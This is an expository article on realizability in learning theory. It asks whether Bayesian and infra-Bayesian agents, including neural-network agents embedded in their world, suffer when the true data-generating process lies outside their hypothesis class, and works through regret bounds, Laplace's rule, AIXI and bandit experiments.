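# Does non-realizability matter in practice for agents built from neural networks?

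## Realizability, and what a learner can guarantee without it

A learning problem is realizable when the learner can represent the process that generates the data. Much of the classical theory of rational learning assumes realizability, including the proofs that a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs come to match the truth as evidence accumulates. The assumption is often harmless in textbook problems, but it is almost certainly false for a machine that acts in the open world, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

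A language-model agent is a neural network that has learned to predict text, running in a loop with tools such as a browser and a code editor. When such an agent works on a company's software, what it observes next depends on the staff, the servers that run it, perhaps other copies of the same network, and whatever it is about to write. An exact model of that world would contain an exact model of the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that no agent can contain an exact model of itself. If they are right, the true process is never among the agent's hypotheses. Whether that harms the agent depends on what its learning is meant to achieve, and some old mathematics about coin flips helps distinguish the possible goals.

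### Hypotheses, priors and a coin

In this literature, a hypothesis is anything that assigns probabilities to the next observation given the observations so far. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses a learner can represent and choose among. The prior is the weight the learner puts on each hypothesis before seeing data, and the posterior is that weight after the learner updates it based on how well each hypothesis has predicted. A Bayesian learner forecasts with the mixture, which is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current weights.

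The class has to leave something out. *No-free-lunch theorems* show, roughly, that no learner does well on every conceivable problem, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesian" theory of learning, concludes from them that an agent cannot start by treating every environment as possible. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true process a probability above zero. (The phrase comes from game theory, where the truth is how the other players will behave.) If the class does not contain the true process, the learner is misspecified. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, likewise calls a statistical model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the distribution the data come from.

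Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases*, traces the study of realizable prediction back to Laplace and his biased coin. An observer watches a series of flips and assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has some fixed bias, and that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaging over all those biases gives a simple forecast, Laplace's rule of succession. After n flips of which h came up heads,

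probability of heads on the next flip = (h + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace illustrated the rule with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it had risen 1,826,213 times. Many critics found the result absurd, but Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) complain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that they ignored Laplace's accompanying explanation.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to three sequences. The first comes from a biased coin, the second strictly alternates heads and tails, and the third comes in blocks of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. Laplace's class contains only coins, so it includes the process behind the first sequence but not those behind the other two.

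### A bound that assumes nothing about the data

Log loss scores a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so the loss is one bit if the forecaster gave the outcome probability 1/2 and two bits if it gave it 1/4. Developers pretrain language models on this loss, which is one reason the results below are relevant to them.

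A forecaster's total loss means little by itself, because some sequences are harder to predict than others. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) note that there is no obvious baseline without assumptions about where the sequence comes from, so they compare the forecaster with a set of reference forecasters. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a chosen competitor, usually the hypothesis in the class with the lowest total loss on that sequence.

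For a Bayesian mixture the bound on regret takes three lines, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) sets them out. Write w(h) for the prior weight of hypothesis h, and h(x) for the probability that h gives to the whole observed sequence x. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

mixture(x) = sum over all h of w(h) · h(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x)

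−log mixture(x) ≤ −log h(x) + log(1/w(h))

So the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of h by more than log(1/w(h)). The argument assumes nothing about where x comes from, so the bound holds even if every hypothesis in the class is false. For example, a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1000 can beat the mixture by a total of at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, however many observations there are. Over a million observations, that averages about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per observation.

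Demski and Garrabrant explain the same fact by treating each hypothesis as an expert and its current weight as the learner's trust in that expert. By Bayes' rule, an expert's weight doubles for every bit by which the mixture falls behind that expert. A weight that starts at 1/1000 can double about ten times before it reaches 1, when the mixture's predictions match the expert's and it cannot fall further behind. This bounds the learner's regret against the best hypothesis in the class, whether or not that hypothesis is true. Theorists call such a bound a best-in-class or agnostic guarantee.

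The guarantee needs a small change for Laplace's rule, which spreads its prior over a continuum, so that no single bias has a weight above zero. *Machine Learning Theory 2026* (Koolen, 2026) gives the rule's worst-case regret over all sequences of T flips as exactly log(T + 1). *Online Prediction & Learning* (Joseph, 2014) gives the proof. Let C be the number of ways to arrange h heads among T flips. Laplace's rule gives each arrangement a probability of 1/((T + 1)·C). A fixed coin gives all C arrangements the same probability, which can therefore be at most 1/C. This is T + 1 times the probability under Laplace's rule. The regret now grows with T, but slowly, and is still below 10 bits after 1,000 flips.

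The guarantee has two limits. It only compares the learner with the hypotheses in the class, so if they all forecast badly, the learner can have low regret and still forecast badly. Including every conceivable hypothesis does not solve this because, as Koolen notes, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the class is too large.

### What the true process adds

If the true process is in the class, with prior weight w, the same inequality holds. The only difference is that we can now choose the true process as the competitor, and no predictor can beat it on average.

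The KL divergence from the truth to a predictor is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with that predictor instead of the true probabilities. It is never negative, and over a sequence it is the sum of the divergences at each step. The bound says this sum is at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. An infinite series of non-negative terms can have a finite sum only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Hutter proves this convergence and its rate in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*.

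*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) states the result in terms of squared error. The expected squared gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, is of order log(1/w). With yes-or-no outcomes and a prior of w = 1/1000, the learner's forecasts miss the true probability by 0.1 or more at most about 345 times in expectation, however many forecasts it makes.

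A stronger result covers beliefs about the whole future. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if a learner gives positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability, its beliefs merge with the true probabilities, even on questions that no finite amount of data could settle, such as whether all ravens are black. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses this theorem as a foundation. For an agent that acts, the merging covers only what happens under the policy it follows.

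If the biased coin comes up heads 70% of the time, Laplace's estimate (h + 1)/(n + 2) tends to 0.7 by the law of large numbers. Leike shows that the rule's forecasts for any fixed number of flips ahead become accurate for every possible bias, but that no learner can achieve full Blackwell–Dubins merging for every bias at once, because the biases form a continuum. People still usually count this case as realizable.

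A learner can score well even if its probabilities are inaccurate. In one of Leike's examples, the true chance of a 1 is 1/3, but a learner always assigns it 1/4. If the score counts only right and wrong guesses, this learner does exactly as well as one that assigns the true probability, since both guess 0 every time.

### When every hypothesis is false

If none of the hypotheses is true and the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior still concentrates, under some conditions, on the hypotheses with the least KL divergence from the truth, which are the nearest available approximations. Berk proved this in the 1960s under strong restrictions, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended it to very large classes. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013)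 shows by example that the usual requirement, a prior with some weight close to the target, is not sufficient once the model is wrong. Jewson observes that more data remove the effect of a poor prior but generally not that of a wrong model.

Strictly alternating flips are not independent draws, but the forecast from Laplace's rule still converges to 1/2. It is exactly 1/2 after every even number of flips, and after every odd number it is slightly more than 1/2 for the side that has just come up. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this a reasonable approximation, which is true for the overall frequency of heads, but the rule has no value for predicting the next flip. Over the first 100 flips its log loss is 103 bits, compared with 100 for a fair-coin forecast and zero for the hypothesis that the flips alternate.

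The doubling blocks are worse. Here is the rule at the end of each of the first six blocks.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Rule's probability of heads | What comes next | Regret against best fixed coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails | 1.0 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 4 heads | 0.8 bits |
| 7 | 5 | 2/3 | 8 tails | 1.4 bits |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 | 16 heads | 1.8 bits |
| 31 | 21 | 2/3 | 32 tails | 2.3 bits |
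| 63 | 21 | 22/65 | 64 heads | 2.8 bits |

After 15 flips the rule gives tails a probability of 11/17, and the next 16 flips are all heads. The forecast returns to one half after five of those heads. Returning to one half takes 11 tails in the next block and 21 heads in the block after that, so the rule gives the wrong outcome the higher probability for about a third of each block, and the blocks keep getting longer. The estimate at the end of each block alternates between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

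The posterior also gets narrower each time. After 1,023 flips, 95% of its weight is on biases between about 0.30 and 0.36. After another 1,024 flips, all heads, 95% of its weight is between about 0.65 and 0.69.

The regret column shows almost none of this. After those 1,023 flips, the rule has lost about 944 bits and the best fixed coin about 939, so the regret is less than 5 bits, within the guaranteed maximum of 10. The guarantee holds but is nearly useless, because no coin can express the real pattern, and a hypothesis that did would have lost nothing.

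Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives conditions that rule out such behaviour. The main one is that each hypothesis's average log loss per observation, measured relative to the truth's, converges to a limit. On the doubling blocks, the proportion of heads never settles, so only the fair coin meets this condition, and there is no nearest coin for the posterior to converge to. Shalizi's further conditions tie the prior to the process that generates the data. He could find no way to guarantee convergence from the prior alone, which is a problem for a learner that has to choose its prior before seeing any data.

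The truth is also outside the hypothesis class in his own running example, but this case is much milder than the doubling blocks. The example is a random sequence in which 1s always come in runs of even length, and the hypotheses are processes that each remember a finite number of past symbols. None is correct, since a run can be longer than any finite memory, but some come arbitrarily close to the truth.

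Trouble can also arise on data that nobody contrived to defeat the learner. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) ran Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, on data whose noise varied in size, while the model assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted its weight to increasingly complex models. They fixed this by raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below 1, which slows the updates. Slower updates would help Laplace's rule little on the doubling blocks. After 1,023 flips, just before the long run of heads, an exponent of 0.1 makes the posterior about three times as wide but leaves its centre near 1/3.

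### What low regret leaves open

Demski and Garrabrant accept the bound on log loss but object that people want more from a learner. They list five things that can go wrong without realizability, and Laplace's coins illustrate most of them.

- The posterior can oscillate forever, as it does on the doubling blocks.
- Probabilities may not be calibrated. For a calibrated forecaster, events that it gives a probability of 2/3 happen about two times in three. Collect the rule's forecasts for the first flip of each block from the second block on: it favours the wrong side every single time. Jewson describes the everyday form of the problem, in which a model's 95% intervals no longer contain the quantity of interest 95% of the time.
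- Estimates of statistics such as the mean may be arbitrarily bad. Jewson gives one mechanism. Log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observed event goes to zero, so a single outlier that the model treats as nearly impossible can drag the whole fit towards itself.
- Estimates of latent variables may be bad. These are quantities that a hypothesis places behind the data and that nobody observes directly. On the alternating sequence the latent variable is the coin's bias, and the posterior becomes ever more certain that it is one half, although no random coin is there to have a bias.
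- The identification of causal structure may not work. In Laplace's class all flips are independent. If each flip in the alternating sequence brings about the next, no quantity of data can put that dependence into the posterior.

Misspecification makes these failures possible, but none of them follows from it alone. On the alternating sequence, the posterior does not oscillate, and the forecasts are calibrated in the aggregate because they are close to one half and heads comes up half the time. Bayes' rule can also be interpreted without assuming that the model is true. Jewson reviews a result showing that the posterior is the best compromise between low log loss on the data and closeness to the prior. Anyone content with that compromise can use the posterior with a model they know to be wrong. Misspecification is a problem for people who wanted to learn something from the posterior other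 than the next forecast.

### Two learners in one agent

An agent built from a neural network contains two learners, and realizability is a different question for each.

The weight-level learner is gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss on training data. Its hypothesis class is the set of predictors that the network can compute under some setting of the weights. The in-context learner is the trained network, whose weights no longer change but whose predictions still adapt to the sequence it is processing, as when a chatbot follows the format of a few examples in its prompt. Li and Teng describe these as an outer process, which changes parameters across many tasks, and an inner process, which adapts to one task through the network's memory.

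An experiment can separately measure how well one network learns from its context and how well it learns in its weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) trains models on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a query image to label. The labels stay fixed throughout training and the query's class always appears among the eight, so a model can answer from its weights or from the context. To separate these, one test uses unfamiliar classes with freshly shuffled labels, so the model has to use the context, and another uses familiar classes that are absent from the context, so it has to use its weights. In looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, gains in learning from context can come with weaker learning in the weights.

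The coins show where realizability comes in. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks by repeating a loop: clear the network's memory, draw a coin with a random bias, flip it 100 times, and take one gradient step towards lower log loss on those flips. All biases were equally likely, so Laplace's rule is the best possible predictor for this training. If the network is expressive enough and training converges fully, the trained network's forecasts match the rule's, and it computes them through its internal activations without changing its weights.

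For the weight-level learner, the true process is drawing a random coin and flipping it, so the problem is realizable if some setting of the weights computes Laplace's rule. For the in-context learner, the true process is whatever produced the one sequence it is given. If the sequence comes from flipping a single biased coin, that process is among the coins the network saw in training, but if the sequence is the doubling blocks, the learner is misspecified, however well the training went. The more exactly it has learned Laplace's rule, the more closely it will reproduce the swings in the table. Real networks only approximate the rule, and Li and Teng prove that an approximation error too small to matter on average can still be large in environments that were rare in training.

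The reverse mismatch is also possible. Presumably no setting of a large language model's weights reproduces the process by which people wrote the internet, so the weight-level problem is not realizable. The same model may still have exactly the right hypothesis available when its prompt is a list of flips from a biased coin.

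## The case that non-realizability undermines agents inside their world

Theorists who think non-realizability is a serious problem point to the size of an exact model of the world and the computation needed to run it. Demski and Garrabrant make the argument from size in *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of *Embedded Agency*, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators rely more on the argument from computation. Their infra-Bayesian theory of learning aims to do without most of the realizability assumption.

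### The size of an exact model

Demski and Garrabrant start with an agent that is larger than its environment, such as a program that plays a small board game. Such an agent can store an exact model of the game, think through every course of action, and keep in mind every way the game might be. An agent inside its world cannot do these things in any straightforward way. An exact model of itself would have to be as big as the agent, leaving no room for the rest of the world.

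This alone doesn't show that the right hypothesis is too big to fit inside a small agent, because a short description can specify something very large. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of pi. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent much smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

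The argument is that a Bayesian agent cannot use a hypothesis whose predictions it cannot compute. If the agent cannot work out what probability the hypothesis gave to the latest observation, it does not know how much to change the hypothesis's weight. For example, an agent that knew all of particle physics still could not derive from it whether a colleague will approve the agent's code.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. An agent that handles it with an ordinary prior faces non-realizability again, because no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior over mathematical claims therefore contains no correct hypothesis, and as the agent updates on more theorems, its beliefs swing wildly when they should settle.

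### The cost of running one

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. The agent has to work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, so it does more computing than any one of them. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this limit irreflexivity.

Suppose a learner runs 1,000 hypotheses at every step and allows each one second of computing. Each step then takes about 1,000 seconds. A world that contains the learner includes that whole computation, along with everything else that happens. A one-second hypothesis could match this world only if some shortcut produced the learner's outputs a thousand times faster than the learner does.

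Any learner that predicts with a mixture of hypotheses can face a world that none of its hypotheses describes exactly. Such a world could run a copy of the learner and always produce whichever bit the learner thinks less likely. The mixture would lose at least one bit at every step, while a hypothesis that described the world exactly would lose nothing. If the learner's class contained that hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1000, this gap would break the mixture's regret bound by the tenth step. A similar break would happen eventually for any positive prior weight, so the class can't contain the hypothesis. Adding it doesn't help, because that creates a new learner, and another world can contradict the new learner's predictions in the same way.

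The real world is rarely so perverse, but Kosoy's case doesn't require it to be. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of models containing an exact description of physical law would be too large to work with, if only because the physical world is computationally far more complex than the agent.

A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected in the comments that a learner doesn't have to simulate a hypothesis to identify it. Suppose someone labels graphs (dots, some of them joined by lines) with whole numbers, and the learner has two hypotheses about the rule. Under the first, the label is the size of the largest clique, a set of dots that are all joined to each other. Under the second, it is the size of the largest independent set, in which no two dots are joined. Both quantities are NP-hard to compute,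 which means that no known method is fast on every graph, and most computer scientists think none exists. But a learner that can choose its own graphs can tell the two hypotheses apart by asking for the label of a single graph, such as ten dots all joined to each other. The label is 10 under the clique rule and 1 under the independent set rule. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the class of hypotheses as a whole and not on how hard each one is to compute.

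Kosoy replied that this is true but mostly immaterial. She finds it extremely implausible that people could in practice specify a class that a learner can feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the universe. By "in practice" she means without already knowing everything about the universe and building that knowledge in.

The example refutes any general rule that learning requires simulation, so the argument now rests on a reasonable judgement about the actual universe. But the objection omits that a learner that has identified the clique rule still cannot compute the label of a large graph, and an agent needs such answers to forecast and plan. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, prove a version of this for the decision problems they study, showing that if finding the best action is hard even when the true hypothesis is known,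 then learning to act well is hard too.

### Certainty about something false

A prior gives probability zero to everything outside its hypothesis class, so a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all easy to compute is certain that the world is too. Kosoy told AXRP that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". She said that this belief is false, so it is no surprise when agents who hold it with probability one run into trouble.

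Demski and Garrabrant read the same mathematics more charitably. Their example is Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs that gives shorter programs more weight. Nobody can compute this mixture, but theorists use it as an ideal of prediction. It guarantees a bounded loss relative to every computable predictor, so on their reading it assumes only that its competitors are computable, not that the world is. If the weights only measure how much to trust each program as an expert, then giving the truth zero weight is not a false belief.

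The charitable reading is enough for total log loss, but the two readings differ when someone wants to learn one part of the world without understanding the rest. In the AXRP episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a simple rule while its odd-numbered bits fit no hypothesis in the prior. A Bayesian can then fail to learn the simple rule.

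For example, suppose a learner starts with equal weight on two hypotheses about a sequence of bits that are all 0. Hypothesis A holds that the even bits are always 0 and that each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Hypothesis B treats the even bits as fair coin flips and makes each odd bit 1 with probability 0.1. A is exactly right about the even bits, but its errors on the odd bits give it a log loss of 3.3 bits per pair, compared with 1.2 for B. After ten pairs, the odds in favour of B are more than three million to one, so the learner keeps forecasting the even bits at about one half.

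A richer class can avoid this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) builds on a theorem about Solomonoff induction when an adversary chooses part of the sequence. The method's raw probabilities for the next bit sum to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. With these raw probabilities, it can fail to learn that each even bit copies the odd bit before it. If they are rescaled to sum to one, the method learns any deterministic, computable rule for the even bits, whatever the odd bits are. Whether this extends to rules that involve chance is an open problem. Kosoy's warning therefore applies to limited classes like the one above, but not to every Bayesian mixture.

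### What AIXI's guarantees assume

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI weights these programs as Solomonoff induction does, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is incomputable, but much of the theory of ideal agents starts from it.

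AIXI keeps the guarantee for prediction whether or not the world is computable, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known guarantees for its actions all assume realizability. If the environment really is a random draw from AIXI's own prior, no agent can expect more reward than AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call this result fairly trivial, since it is close to the definition of AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI need not earn the most reward in any individual environment, only on average under that prior.

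A more substantial result covers a variant that uses Thompson sampling. This agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, 2016) proves that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best achievable, assuming that the true environment belongs to a known countable class.

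The bound on log loss does not extend to choosing actions, because an agent sees only what followed from the action it took and cannot tell what reward a different policy would have received. A predictor can score every hypothesis after each observation, including those whose predictions it ignored. Some actions also cannot be undone. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, describes two environments in which the first choice is final. In one, action A leads to a good outcome forever and action B to a bad one, and in the other the outcomes are reversed, so no agent can do well in both.

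An agent can fall into that trap even when its hypotheses include the truth, so realizability is not sufficient for good action either. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically. If the prior puts most of its weight on worlds where departing from some routine brings permanent disaster, the agent will keep to the routine and never see the evidence that departing is safe. The thesis also examines Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Across all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, so this criterion does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

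AIXI's own world may violate the realizability assumption. AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, a world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's hypothesis class, and proofs that assume realizability no longer apply. (Researchers have repaired this with reflective oracles, which let such agents model one another.) Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that models its actions and observations as a single sequence. In an environment that repeats each action back to the agent, some sequences of actions prevent this version from ever settling on that rule. In the proof, however, an adversary chooses those actions, and the agent might never choose them itself.

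Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without realizability. Their main objection is that AIXI defines rational action only for an agent much bigger than the world it learns about, which no real agent can be. They are less worried that the world might be incomputable.

### A bet that a Bayesian cannot refuse

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which a Bayesian loses money because it lacks the right hypothesis. A predictor called Omega knows the answers to two yes/no questions, where each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega can also foresee how the Bayesian would bet on each question. Omega chooses one question to ask, and the Bayesian may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Since Omega models the Bayesian, irreflexivity implies that the Bayesian cannot also have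 an exact model of Omega.

Bob is a Bayesian who gives each answer a probability of 1/2. He expects to gain 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.05 per round, so he bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In the remaining three quarters, Omega can ask him one that he will get wrong. His real average is

1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475 per round.

Bob will keep betting however much he loses, as long as he believes that his bet has no effect on the answer. Whatever he has learned about Omega, once he hears the question he has some probability p that the answer is yes. A bet on yes is then worth 2.1p − 1 dollars to him, and a bet on no is worth 2.1(1 − p) − 1. Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2, so one of the bets always looks worth at least five cents, and no single value of p makes declining the best option. To stop, Bob would have to believe that betting on an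 answer makes it less likely to be true.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a set of distributions as her hypothesis instead of a single one. They all give each answer a probability of 1/2, but they differ in how Omega's choice of question depends on the answers. She values each option by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. If she plans to bet yes on whichever question Omega asks, the worst case is that Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, and her expected payoff is −$0.475. Every other plan that always bets does equally badly under some distribution in the set. Declining pays zero under all of them, so she declines.

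Ingrid would do better with a coin whose flips Omega could not foresee. She could wait for the question, flip the coin to choose her bet, and be right half the time, for an average gain of five cents. Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy refuse to assume such a coin in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They argue that an agent's source of randomness may be biased, insecure or missing, and that the environment may be able to read it. If Omega in fact picked questions at random, Ingrid would be giving up five cents a round by being cautious.

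### Hypotheses that leave things open

Ingrid's set is a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members). In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis about the world is a credal set, and the agent can put a prior over many of them. A hypothesis can then describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. One of Kosoy's examples is the set of all distributions under which every even-numbered bit is 0, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. Appel and Kosoy suggest a household robot that predicts objects with ordinary probabilities but describes people only by a credal set, since people may react to the robot in ways it cannot foresee.

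Kosoy explained on AXRP that averaging over the set would defeat the purpose, because the average is a single distribution and has guarantees only for worlds that match the prior. With the worst-case rule, the agent gets at least the guaranteed expected reward whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

Updating takes some care. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two reward schemes applies. The first gives a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second gives 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever side lands, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under either scheme. Saying "heads" when the coin lands heads guarantees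 an average of only 0.25.

If the coin lands heads, an agent that discards the tails branch finds that each word earns 0 in its worst case, so it has no reason to keep to the plan. An infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned had the coin landed tails, which is 0.5 under one scheme and 0.25 under the other. With these amounts added, "tails" is still the better choice.

The theory still needs a true hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy say only that the assumption becomes much weaker and more realistic, requiring only that at least one of the sets contain the world. A very wide set easily meets this requirement but guarantees little. For example, the set of all distributions certainly contains the truth, but its worst case is the worst possible outcome. The theory is useful to the extent that the real world has properties simple enough to learn and specific enough to act on.

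One alternative is a best-in-class guarantee for actions, like the one for log loss. Kosoy and Pathak report that such guarantees are hard to get outside supervised learning, where a learner predicts labels from examples. For agents whose actions change their situation, these guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data. Infra-Bayesian theory sets an easier standard by comparing the agent with someone who knows which set is true, but not what the world will do within it, and who therefore plans for the worst.

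Most of the results so far concern bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that for a broad family of bandits, the agent's total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a basic form of reinforcement learning, but without an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found the first efficient algorithm with the √T rate, for a case in which all the constraints are linear and both the options and the outcomes form a ball. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), the problem becomes NP-hard, so the limits on computation that motivated the theory also restrict its use.

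### Infra-Bayesian learners in experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set and ran it on four ordinary two-armed bandits, where it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

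They then tried a bandit whose payoff probabilities could change at every step. The first arm's chance of paying out was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. It beat Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. But this comparison shows little, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. The infra-Bayesian agent chose optimally, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

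Their most informative experiment is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm has the higher chance of reward but not to whether the world is risky, and it plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that the world is risky.

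| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
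| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with the wrong prior. But when most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose the worse arm about 99 times. It learns which arm gives the higher reward, then avoids that arm for the rest of the run because a trap would be there.

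Aryal and colleagues call the wrong prior misspecified, but it gives risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the truth is among the Bayesian's hypotheses and the problem is realizable. Because a catastrophe cannot happen in a safe world, a single one reveals that the world is risky. The experiment shows the harm a bad prior can do when mistakes have severe consequences, but it does not test what happens when the truth is missing from the hypothesis class.

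These agents also contain no neural network. They choose between two options in a world with no changing state, using a few hypotheses written by hand. The researchers list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation (using a model such as a neural network in place of explicit tables) as open problems. The agents' regret also still grows in proportion to time T, not √T as in the theory.

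In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning, including the transformers behind today's language models, already learns with the kind of prior her programme seeks, one that favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough for the real world, and is practical to compute with. But she worries that without a theory, experiments give little confidence about how such systems will behave in new domains or at larger scales.

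## The case that competing with the best available predictor is enough

People who think non-realizability matters little in practice argue that if an agent can't hold a true model of its world, neither can any rival. On their view, a bounded reasoner has done all it can if it does nearly as well as every predictor anyone could have used in its place. The regret bound for Bayesian mixtures already guarantees this relative to any fixed class of predictors, whatever the world is like, but it doesn't determine which class to compete with or why.

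### Why every learner needs a bias

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these examples, and they split evenly among the 19 possible answers. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely therefore learns nothing about where 0 goes, which is a small example of a No Free Lunch theorem.

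Most people would guess that every number goes to itself, but the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the examples equally well and sends 0 to 9. Learning theory favours small classes of functions, since a learner that chooses from one is less likely to fit the examples by luck. But class size can't be used to choose between these two functions, because each belongs to an equally small class. The first is one of the 361 straight lines, and the second is in the class formed by fixing its cubic and quadratic terms and leaving the other two coefficients free.

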